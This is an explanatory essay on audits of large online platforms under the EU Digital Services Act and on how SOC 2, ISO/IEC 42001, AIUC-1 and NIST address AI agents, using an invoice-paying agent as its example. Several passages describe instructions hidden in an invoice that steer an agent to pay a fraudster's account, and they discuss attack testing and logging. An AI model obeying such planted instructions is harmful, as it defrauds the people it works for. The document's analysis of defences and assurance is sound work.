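The auditor must always test the platform's internal controls and analyse information about its compliance, such as system logs or documents on how the algorithms interact. Tests of the algorithm itself are required only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. In the regulation's recitals, introductory notes that guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves, the Commission says that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, for example in simulated environments, by collecting data from the live service, or by trying to make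 the system fail. An auditor who is satisfied with the internal controls and compliance information can therefore skip these tests.

For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". In the comments, the auditor may suggest improvements or criticise the platform's benchmarks, but the platform still counts as compliant. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

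When the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to produce an audit implementation report. It may reject a recommendation, but must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

### The results of the first two rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has an interest in the subject because it audits TikTok.

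| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing platforms, because one late notice policy can lead to the same opinion as a dozen serious breaches. The fall in negative conclusions on individual duties is more encouraging, but the 2025 figures include four new services, and the percentages appear to leave out duties on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If so, the figures would improve if an auditor gave no conclusion on a duty instead of a negative one.

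In 2025, platforms most often failed Article 16(5), which requires them to promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave negative conclusions on it in 43 percent of reports. Article 34(1) requires platforms to identify and assess "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, public debate or fundamental rights. Auditors' conclusions on that duty were negative in only 5 percent of reports and positive with comments in 45 percent, and in 18 percent the auditors could not reach a conclusion.

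Platforms are probably not better at assessing their effects on society than at replying to users' reports. Replies are easier to audit, because an auditor can sample the reports and check when the replies went out, while there is no agreed standard for a good enough risk assessment.

### What auditors tested on recommender systems

Article 27(3) requires a platform that offers several recommendation options to let users choose among them and change their choice at any time. Article 38 requires at least one option that does not use profiling. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked the Article 27(3) duty at four platforms in the 2024 round.

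EY, the auditor of YouTube, compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that users' choices influenced the system, but did not report how large the effect was. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting existed, worked and was easy to reach, and it wrote nearly the same thing about both. KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender system, so it could not determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period.

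Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok's auditor reached negative conclusions where it admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors reached positive ones on evidence that seems no stronger. Someone who compared only the conclusions would think TikTok had the worst controls, when it may just have had a more candid auditor. The researchers read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more tests.

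In the 2025 round, auditors gave no negative conclusions on recommender duties, compared with 13 to 25 percent the year before, according to KPMG. In their comments, auditors mostly asked platforms to explain better how much weight each factor has in recommendations. No platform had controls good enough for the auditor to rely on them alone.

These duties concern settings and explanations, so a platform can meet them and still recommend harmful videos. The explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos shown to these accounts by saying that the user had commented on similar videos. An auditor who only read TikTok's documentation would probably not have noticed the error. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run simulated accounts and record what the accounts are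 shown, for example to check whether apparent minors get advertising based on profiling.

### Duties left without a conclusion

In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their systemic-risk duties, because the Commission was investigating those platforms. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group says this is because the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

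The stated reason has some merit, since accountants can normally disclaim a conclusion when evidence is missing. But a regulator's file is nearly always confidential, and the auditor has its own right of access to the platform's data and staff. If an open investigation is enough to prevent a conclusion, the duties that most concern the regulator will go unaudited.

The practice has continued. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram in 2025. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that, in the newest reports, KPMG left out TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency duties and its tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left out seven areas at the online marketplace Shein, including how Shein explains its recommender system and lets users change it. The Commission had opened an investigation into that system's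 transparency in February (European Commission, 2026).

### X and its two auditors

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, departed from the industry guidance by giving conclusions on duties under investigation. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of its data risks but never provided it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard and had not considered that leaving the posts up might be a risk.

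X declined to carry out these recommendations, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO, whose report, published by X (2025), covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and gives no conclusion on the duties under investigation. X could have predicted this from BDO's membership of the industry group, though companies change auditors for many reasons, and some EU audit rules require them to.

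By KPMG's count, every conclusion that BDO did give on an individual duty was positive or positive with comments. BDO's overall opinion was still negative because of the number of open investigations. This seems inconsistent with the delegated regulation, which requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion. EY responded to the same problem at Facebook and Instagram by giving no overall opinion.

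### Auditors compared with the Commission

| Platform and subject | Auditor | European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X, systemic risks | FTI: negative (2024); BDO: no conclusion (2025) | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| X, advertising transparency | BDO: no conclusion (2025) | Breach, part of a €120 million fine (December 2025) |
| TikTok, protection of minors | KPMG: no conclusion (2024 and 2026) | Preliminary findings of breach (2026) |
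| AliExpress, illegal products | KPMG: no conclusion (2024); FTI: safeguards not shown to be effective (2026) | €550 million fine |

The only clear agreement in the table is on AliExpress. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI concluded the company had failed to show that its safeguards against suspected counterfeits and other illegal or unsafe goods worked well enough, while AliExpress rated its own fraud risk as "very low". However, the Commission was already investigating AliExpress before the first audit reports came out, so FTI already knew which problems to examine.

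KPMG gave no conclusion in its audit of TikTok, so the European Commission had nothing to disagree with. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive, and that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm (EUbusiness' *TikTok under EU pressure over addictive design that could harm children* (2026)). It considered TikTok's screen-time tools "easy to dismiss", according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). In July it added that minors could make their accounts public, letting anyone see their posts (European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026)). These findings are not final, but parents can learn much more from them than from KPMG's report.

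Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommender systems in 2025, but this does not contradict the Commission's February findings. The auditors had checked the duties on explanations and user options, while the Commission was looking at risk and at harm to minors. The audited periods had also all ended before the Commission published its findings.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, offers a clearer example of a difference in criteria. Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Solarova and colleagues report that EY judged this by the age the user had stated. By that benchmark, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 is an adult, and Meta could comply while showing the child profiled adverts. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines under which a user's stated age is no longer sufficient, according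 to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The guidelines came after EY's first audit, are not binding, and concern the broader duty to keep minors safe. EY therefore did not contradict them, but it would have faced a much harder question if it had started from them.

### Who sets the benchmark?

Albert also objects that the first-round audits left platforms largely free to define the standards for judging their own risk management. Under the delegated regulation, auditors base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor considers inadequate, the auditor should still conclude "positive with comments", so a platform can pass with low benchmarks.

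Auditors also avoided setting thresholds. The act requires a platform to do a risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on systemic risks. In at least three first-round reports, the auditor advised the platform to write a clearer policy on when to do these assessments. The auditor would have had to decide what "critical" means before finding that a particular launch had needed one.

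Auditors can reply that they need criteria before they can give an opinion. The first-round audits followed ISAE 3000, which rules out vague criteria. If the law is open-ended and the regulator has issued no guidance, the platform's benchmark may be the only one available. KPMG attributes the many comments on systemic risk duties to the broad and subjective interpretation of those duties, and thinks more guidance is needed.

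This is a good reason for the Commission to write benchmarks, but a weak reason to sign a positive conclusion without them, because an auditor who considers the available criteria unsuitable can decline to conclude. The vague duties also have specific parts. Article 34(2) lists factors that a platform must consider, including its recommender system, and FTI could compare X's risk assessment with that list without inventing a standard.

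Published guidance seems to be changing what platforms measure themselves against. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their child protection with the Commission's guidelines in their 2026 risk assessments. Pornhub still refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would harm adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. FTI had reached the same conclusion a year earlier, when the guidelines were only months old, so the choice of auditor may have mattered as much as the guidelines.

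## Do existing security and management certificates cover AI agents?

Online platforms in the EU must give their auditors access to data, staff and test systems. A company shopping for an AI agent rarely gets that kind of access, so it relies mostly on documents the vendor already has. Two of the most relevant are a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on the vendor's controls over its systems and data, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A buyer can learn a good deal from both about how carefully the vendor works, but neither normally shows whether, for example, the vendor's agent pays the right invoices.

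### What a SOC 2 report contains

System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports cover companies that provide services to other companies. According to the Journal of Accountancy, SOC 1 covers controls relevant to the customers' financial reporting, SOC 2 covers the vendor's systems and the data they process, and SOC 3 covers the same subjects as SOC 2 in a report for general use. Eric Ratcliffe, whose firm 360 Advanced audits vendors and hires a competitor to audit it every year, says in Jackson Lewis' *We Get Privacy* that the reports are for any vendor handling customer data.

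A SOC 2 report is an attestation in the accountants' sense. The vendor describes its system and asserts that its controls are adequate, and the auditor gives reasonable assurance on both. The auditor uses the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the vendor decides which of the others to add. Processing integrity is the most relevant to an invoice agent, because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Many buyers would benefit from checking first whether the report includes it.

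The criteria are broad, and each vendor designs its own controls to meet them. One criterion, for example, expects a vendor to authorise, test and approve changes to its systems. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus" to consider when judging those controls. The auditor then assesses whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the vendor will keep its commitments to customers. If the vendor has promised 99.9 percent availability but nothing about paying invoices correctly, the auditor has little reason to look at payments.

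The vendor also writes the system description, which sets the boundaries of the audit. A vendor may have years of SOC 2 reports on its invoice-storage software before it adds an agent. A report does not cover the agent unless the description includes it, even if the vendor displays the same SOC 2 logo next to both products.

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and their results. If the auditor picks 25 software changes and finds two that nobody approved, the report lists this as an exception. The opinion can still be unmodified if the auditor thinks the vendor met the criterion, for example because another control would have caught a bad change. So a buyer who reads only the opinion can miss the test results, which are the most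 useful part of the report.

A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion with no pass mark, and its quality depends on the auditor, though vendors often say they are "SOC 2 certified". According to the Journal of Accountancy's podcast, technology companies now help vendors prepare for the audit, and some promise "fast and easy" reports, which has raised concerns about credibility.

### Suppliers and customers outside the audit

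The invoice vendor probably rents servers from a cloud company and pays a model provider for the language model that reads the invoices. If the vendor needs a supplier's controls to meet the criteria, it can include them in the audit or carve them out. If it carves them out, the description states which controls the vendor assumes the supplier has, but the auditor tests only how the vendor monitors the supplier, for instance whether someone reads the supplier's own SOC 2 report each year. The vendor will usually carve out a large model provider, which has little reason to let one customer's auditor test its controls.

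A vendor that meets a criterion through a supplier should describe how it does so rather than call the criterion "not applicable", according to Moss Adams' *Demystify SOC 2* (2023). The description at least shows the buyer whose report to ask for next. But if the vendor decides that the model provider is an ordinary supplier whose controls it does not need, its report may barely mention the company whose model chooses which invoices to pay. Even if the buyer obtains the provider's report, that report will probably cover the security of the provider's servers and little of how the model behaves when it reads an invoice.

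The report also lists controls that the vendor assumes its customers have. For the invoice agent, the customer might have to set the 10,000-dollar approval limit, keep the register of suppliers' bank accounts accurate, and tell the vendor when an employee with access leaves. If the customer neglects these, it can't rely on the auditor's conclusion, however good the vendor's controls are.

The customer needs some checks on the agent's work as well. FEI (2026), an association of finance executives, describes four in a framework for AI in financial reporting. Applied to the invoice agent, they might look like this:

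- an employee approves certain decisions, such as the first payment to a new bank account;
- staff run the agent on old invoices for which they already know the right outcome;
- a second AI model processes the same invoices, and staff look into any disagreements;
- software searches for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in payments to one supplier.

FEI recommends checking outcomes in these ways instead of trying to audit the AI's inner workings. A company could do all four checks without the vendor's help, and the vendor's SOC 2 report will not show whether the company does any of them.

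### What SOC 2 would establish about the invoice agent

SOC 2 is strongest on access. The auditor would check that the vendor limits who can reach customers' invoices and removes people's access when they leave. If the vendor reviews the agent's account the way it reviews an employee's, the auditor can also check what the agent is allowed to do, such as whether it can edit a supplier's bank details.

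Change approval is nearly as well covered. Under the current points of focus, nobody should be able to approve or test their own work, according to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*. An auditor could therefore discover that one engineer had rewritten and released the agent's instructions alone, but only if the vendor puts such edits through its change procedure. If the vendor treats them as ordinary settings, they won't appear in the list of changes the auditor samples. An update the model provider makes on its own servers won't appear there either, although it could alter the agent's behaviour more than anything the vendor's engineers did that year.

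Instructions planted in an invoice are a harder case. A fraudster could send a PDF with white text on a white background telling the agent to use a new bank account. An agent that obeys still uses its own valid login and runs approved software, so every access and change control can work as designed while the money goes to the fraudster. Calling the supplier before the first payment to a changed account would help, but SOC 2 does not specifically require it.

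If the report includes processing integrity, and the vendor has made commitments about accuracy, the auditor will test controls over payments. Even then, a small sample is unlikely to reveal rare errors. Suppose a company processes 20,000 invoices a month and the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, or 20 a month. An auditor who checked 25 randomly chosen payments would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of finding any of the errors (1 − 0.999²⁵). A sample of that size can show whether staff routinely follow a procedure, but an agent's rare errors can still cost its owner a lot of money.

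The buyer could also ask for a SOC 1 report, since wrong payments end up in its accounts. The vendor chooses the report's control objectives, which might include ensuring that the agent pays only invoices that match an order and a delivery. The auditor would then examine controls over payments more directly than in a SOC 2 report limited to security.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls covering subjects such as testing, event logs and suppliers, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. A certifying body first reviews the documents and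 then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

For the invoice agent, the certificate would be decent evidence that the vendor has thought about what could go wrong and made someone responsible for it. The certifier might review the agent's risk assessment and find that it omits planted instructions. But the vendor decides how much risk to accept. If it records that the agent obeys 5 percent of planted instructions, and a manager accepts this under the vendor's procedure, the management system may conform to the standard. The buyer would probably never see the figure, because the vendor shares the certificate but usually not the audit report. A SOC 2 Type II report is better in this respect because the buyer can read the tests.

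ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit every kind of AI, which makes it hard to include performance thresholds. Richard Jackson of EY told the Journal of Accountancy that people tolerate much less precision in AI that books a holiday than in AI that performs heart surgery, and that auditors need to supplement such frameworks. Buyers should also check the certificate's scope, because a vendor can certify one division or product and leave out another.

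A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements for certifying bodies, including on their auditors' competence, to the general rules for certifying management systems. This gives buyers some protection from certifiers who know nothing about AI, but a certificate still doesn't mean that the agent itself has been tested.

| Question about the invoice agent | SOC 2 Type II report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
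| --- | --- | --- |
| Do former staff lose their access? | Yes, the auditor tests a sample | Only indirectly |
| Does a second person approve changes? | Yes, for changes the vendor records | The vendor should have a procedure |
| Does the agent pay the right invoices? | Partly, if the report includes processing integrity | No |
| Does it resist planted instructions? | Usually no | The vendor should have assessed the risk |
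| Does the model provider have good controls? | Not if the vendor carved it out | The vendor should have a process for managing suppliers |
| Has the customer set sensible limits? | No, the report assumes it | No |

### The AICPA's proposed changes

According to the security consultancy Tevora, the current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, with points of focus from 2022. The AICPA made the 2022 revision in October, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so auditors have had to fit AI into the older criteria. The accounting firm Baker Tilly does this by adding AI risks to the components of the COSO framework, the general model of internal control on which the criteria are based. A vendor could, for instance, cover planted instructions in the risk assessment it already does for SOC 2.

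In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new Trust Services Criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft merges overlapping criteria, drops some and adds others. Several new points of focus deal with AI. They concern how a vendor governs and monitors its models, manages the data used to train them, guards against poisoned data and prompt manipulation, discloses which outputs come from AI, and handles the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors may adopt them earlier. Vendors could therefore still share reports based on the old criteria for much of 2028.

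The point on prompt manipulation should help with the invoice agent, because an auditor who follows it will ask what the vendor does about planted instructions. However, a vendor's controls don't have to address every point of focus. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the vendor and the auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion as a whole. The points still matter in practice, and EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned vendors that the last revision might require them to change their controls and disclosures. A vendor that filters invoices for hidden text could satisfy the new point, but a point of focus is poorly suited to specifying how many attacks the filter must stop.

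On 17 November the AICPA also asked for comments on an update to the criteria for the system description, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. These criteria matter for agents because they determine what a vendor has to disclose about its system. A buyer would learn a lot from a description that named the model behind the agent, listed what the agent can do without approval, and explained how the vendor finds out when the model changes.

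### New criteria or a new profession?

Better points of focus won't settle the larger disagreement over whether accountants' rules are the right basis for auditing AI. Brown wants to keep the accountants' framework and add the missing criteria, and worries about efforts to redefine from scratch what makes an auditor independent or a report credible, since accountants have been answering those questions for decades.

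Several organisations are trying to build a form of AI assurance that is at least partly new. In September 2025 the UK government committed £11 million to AI assurance and gathered a group to prepare for a future profession with its own code of ethics and skills framework. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is writing a code of conduct. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants a mature profession that a few consultancies do not control. In April 2026 Virginia passed a law ordering a study of whether "independent verification organizations" could assess AI models and applications. Brown thinks most of these efforts are compatible with the accountants' standards.

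Brown's main evidence is the EU's platform audits, which the European Commission modelled on ISAE 3000. Brown says the large accounting firms handled questions of procedure well, such as whether a platform had a risk process, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because each firm had to develop its own criteria from the text of the law. Brown's firm, BABL AI, had lobbied for this design, and Brown considers it vindicated.

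Missing criteria do not explain why auditors declined to give conclusions on duties under investigation, or why they reached opposite conclusions about recommender settings on evidence that seemed equally weak. These were failures of judgement, and possibly of courage, by firms from the established audit profession. But New York's hiring-tool audits show the risk of building a new audit system from scratch. The city required no qualifications, and some auditors calculated bias ratios from randomly generated scores. An accountant bound by ISAE 3000 would have had to consider whether such data was appropriate evidence.

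Brown also concedes that there are gaps besides criteria. AI systems can give different results each time they run, and nobody has settled how many runs an auditor needs or when an error rate counts as material. Suppose the agent handles the same invoice correctly in 99 of 100 runs. If that rate held across all 20,000 invoices, it would make 200 mistakes a month, and an auditor would have no agreed way to decide whether that contradicts the vendor's claim that the agent "pays invoices accurately". Few people know both how to run an assurance engagement and how to test an AI system.

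A company can readily set a criterion that its invoice agent must ignore instructions planted in an invoice. Gathering evidence that it does is much harder, because the auditor can't sample tricks that fraudsters haven't invented yet. The work requires people who are good at attacking AI systems. There is a strong case for new audit methods, but little reason to create a separate profession, since accountants may already bring in such specialists.

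Accountants have extended their standards to new subjects before. The AICPA's proposed revision of its general attestation standards includes two new sections on sustainability reporting, and the AICPA could eventually write one for AI. For agents, it has already gone beyond updating SOC 2. In October 2026, it and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a separate assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is being piloted, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

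## What do the first audit standards for AI agents require?

The AICPA's partner in the new certification, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a venture-backed startup that sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a voluntary standard written for agents. Auditors review the audited company's controls, as they do for SOC 2, but testers also attack the agent and record what it does.

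Companies can already get an AIUC-1 certificate. The US government's work on agents began with proposals and questions. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a scheme for AI in general and has drafted one for agents. A group of researchers has also proposed levels for grading audits of the largest AI developers.

### The six domains of AIUC-1

AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against it. A consortium of more than 60 security leaders from large companies also took part. Many of them decide whether their employers may buy an agent. Their involvement counts in the standard's favour because the IAASB prefers criteria that the users of a report helped to choose.

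AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six domains, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. In July 2026, AIUC listed many of them by number in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. The last column of the table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Domain | Some of the controls | Example for an invoice agent |
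| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Data and privacy | Limits on the data the agent can reach (A003) | It can read purchase orders but not the payroll |
| B. Security | Adversarial testing (B001), access control (B007) | Testers hide false payment instructions in invoices |
| C. Safety | Testing and approval before release (C002) | Someone approves the test results before the agent pays anyone |
| D. Reliability | Limits on tools (D003), tests of tool calls (D004) | It can pay a supplier but cannot edit the supplier's bank details |
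| E. Accountability | Approval of changes (E004), checks on suppliers (E006), logs (E015) | Switching to another language model needs approval |
| F. Society | Guardrails against hacking and threats to national security | Nobody can use it to break into other companies' systems |

### How an auditor would check the agent's tools

A tool, in this context, is a function the agent can call, such as one that sends a payment. AIUC gives the example of an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The aim is that the agent uses only approved tools, within the authority and transaction limits assigned to it. AIUC lists this evidence:

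- D003.1, "tool authorization and validation configuration", meaning the settings that determine which tools the agent may call and check what it sends to them;
- D003.2, "rate or transaction limits";
- D003.3, "tool-call records";
- D003.4, "human approval for sensitive actions", which a company may add as a supplement;
- D004.1, a test in which someone tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its scope.

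The tool settings and transaction limits resemble the hard limits on trading algorithms, which are useless if nobody has connected them, as happened at Knight Capital. AIUC-1 auditors review the production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that does such audits. An auditor would have a fair chance of noticing that a payment limit blocked nothing by tracing it through the production code, but not by reading only the company's policy.

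The size of the limit matters too, but AIUC gives no figure for D003.2, and a single figure would probably not suit every agent. Suppose the company caps its invoice agent at 1,000 payments an hour. If the agent malfunctioned and made payments just under the 10,000-dollar approval threshold, it could send out almost 10 million dollars in an hour without exceeding the cap. The agent normally pays 20,000 invoices a month, or about 125 per working hour, so a cap of 250 would allow for busy days and limit the loss to about 2.5 million dollars an hour. An auditor who only confirms that a limit exists and works would pass either cap.

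Limits on tools also do little against planted instructions that change only the recipient of an ordinary payment, so the attack tests matter most for this threat. Schellman says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with tests repeated every quarter. The auditors reassess the controls once a year. This testing is an advance on SOC 2, whose current criteria do not specifically require anyone to attack an agent, but it is harder to say how much a series of clean tests proves.

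AIUC wants the report on such a test to record the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk. The company using the agent then decides whether that risk is acceptable. If the agent obeyed three of 2,000 planted instructions, one company might accept that because its staff phone every supplier whose bank details change, but a company without that check should probably refuse.

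### What a company can leave out

The optional requirements in AIUC-1 include detecting high-risk outputs and having people review them (C007), giving staff ways to intervene (C009), managing quality (E013), and keeping documents such as descriptions of the system and of who is responsible for what (E017). Human approval for sensitive tools is a supplemental control (D003.4).

So an invoice agent could apparently be certified even if nobody approves its large payments and staff have no tested way to stop it mid-run. The failure plans (E001 to E003) are not marked as optional, so the company should at least have written down what it will do when something goes wrong. European trading firms, by contrast, must have a kill function. It's odd that AIUC leaves intervention optional in its own standard, because it advised the Financial Stability Board that staff at financial institutions should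 be able to pause an agent or revoke its access, and that someone should test whether this works.

AIUC may have good reasons for making some requirements optional. An agent that only summarises meetings needs no approval step, and a long list of required controls would discourage small vendors. But two agents with the same certificate may have met different requirements, so a buyer should ask which optional ones the vendor chose.

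Logging, on the other hand, appears in AIUC's examples for most of the practices the board proposed. The controls under E015 cover the agent's activity, the steps it executes, and the storage and integrity of the logs. AIUC advised the board against relying on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took. AIUC prefers records of inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, permissions used and human approvals. If a supplier disputed a payment, an auditor could check these against the bank's records.

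### Who tests, who audits and who issues the certificate

An accredited outside auditor assesses the company's controls. BSI, the British standards organisation, also does these assessments, which its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls the "Operational Controls Audit". AIUC runs the attack tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate.

AIUC also decides who may audit. It gave Sensiba provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then observed the firm's audit of Cresta, which makes an AI platform for customer service. Sensiba received full accreditation in November and was then one of only a few firms to have it. By contrast, Schellman got its accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, an outside accreditation body. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. Combining these roles creates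 conflicts of interest.

One firm takes responsibility for all the evidence in the accountants' attestation, but responsibility for an AIUC-1 certificate is split between the auditor, who answers for the review of controls, and AIUC, which answers for the attacks used to test the agent. If an agent passed because the testers used an older version than the one in production, either side might have assumed that the other had checked the version. A careful auditor would compare the version numbers, and a buyer can ask who compared them.

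A company can also have an agent certified for its own use. KPMG did this with aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews its professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. It was the first AIUC-1 certificate for one of the four largest accounting firms, according to CFO Dive. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli said the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk. An interviewing agent is a fairly low-risk first case, since it may mishandle confidential information but doesn't pay suppliers.

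AIUC-1 is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents have fewer incidents than others. Comparing them would require incident records from companies with and without certification. Even if certified agents did have fewer incidents, certification might not be the reason, because the companies that volunteer for it are probably more careful to begin with.

### What counts as the agent?

*What to Make of AIUC-1* objects that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what the certificate covers. The invoice vendor might certify the component that reads invoices and matches them to orders, but leave out the one that sends the money. Its sales staff could still truthfully say that the company had a certified invoice agent.

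The assessment begins by defining which systems are in scope, and a company with several agents typically starts with the one that poses the highest risk, according to Schellman. This is sensible, but it relies on the company's own judgment of its risks. New York's employers could use similar discretion to stay outside the law on hiring tools. A vendor, by contrast, has an incentive to be audited because it wants a certificate to show, so the danger is that the certificate covers only part of the product.

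In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposed defining an AI agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It defined the "agentic system" as everything the agent works through, including the model, its instructions, memory, tools, permissions, other agents and the people who oversee it. The system's "operating envelope" is the set of tasks, data, tools, counterparties and limits for which someone has approved it.

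The envelope is the most useful of these to a buyer. If the invoice agent's certificate listed approval for payments under 10,000 dollars to registered suppliers, a customer who raised the limit to 50,000 could see that the test results no longer matched how it used the agent. A definition of "agent" alone wouldn't show this.

Even an audit with a broad scope covers only what the assessors examined. AIUC told the board that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled at the customer. It recommends that financial institutions assess important deployments themselves, with one team making the case for the agent, a separate team challenging it and internal auditors checking the controls. They would bring in outsiders where their own staff lack the independence, skills or access. This is close to how banks validate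 credit models. AIUC's warning about certificates is more credible because it runs against the commercial interest in outside assurance that AIUC discloses.

### The joint certification with the AICPA

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

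Each half makes up for a weakness in the other. The SOC 2 half would cover access and software changes at the invoice vendor, while the attack tests would show how the agent responds to a doctored invoice. Buyers could ask for one set of documents instead of the two they need now, which may cover different products and periods. The arrangement also lets accounting firms sell agent testing without inventing their own criteria, the problem Brown saw in the EU's platform audits.

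The AICPA's involvement does not change the attestation standards or the current SOC 2 criteria. It also leaves open whether the accountant's opinion in the pilot will cover AIUC's tests. The accountant could treat AIUC as a specialist, evaluate its tests and sign one opinion that covers them. Or the accountant could sign the usual SOC 2 opinion and AIUC could issue its certificate alongside, but a reader might then assume that the accounting firm had vouched for the attack tests when it had vouched only for the controls. The first option would be much more valuable, but it requires accountants who understand the tests well enough to challenge them.

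### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. It sets no requirements that an auditor could use.

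That month NIST's cybersecurity centre also released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), about agents that organisations use on their own systems. NIST asks for comments on how to identify an agent, how it should prove its identity, how to decide what it may do, and how to limit the damage from planted instructions. It also asks about auditing and non-repudiation, which means having proof that prevents a party from later denying an action. These questions include how agents can log their actions in a tamper-proof record and how to trace each action back to the person who authorised it.

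Suppose the invoice agent sends 40,000 dollars to a new supplier, and the log records that the finance department's account approved the payment. If six employees and the agent all use that account, any of the employees can deny having approved it. Giving the agent its own account solves only part of the problem, because the employees would still share theirs. Each employee could also approve payments with a personal cryptographic key, which produces a digital signature covering the supplier, the bank account and the amount. The payment system would refuse any large payment without a matching signature. An auditor could then verify who approved each large payment, and the agent could not reuse an old approval for a different one.

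The log also needs protection from tampering. One common method is to store in each entry a hash (a short code calculated from an entry's contents) of the previous entry. If someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor.

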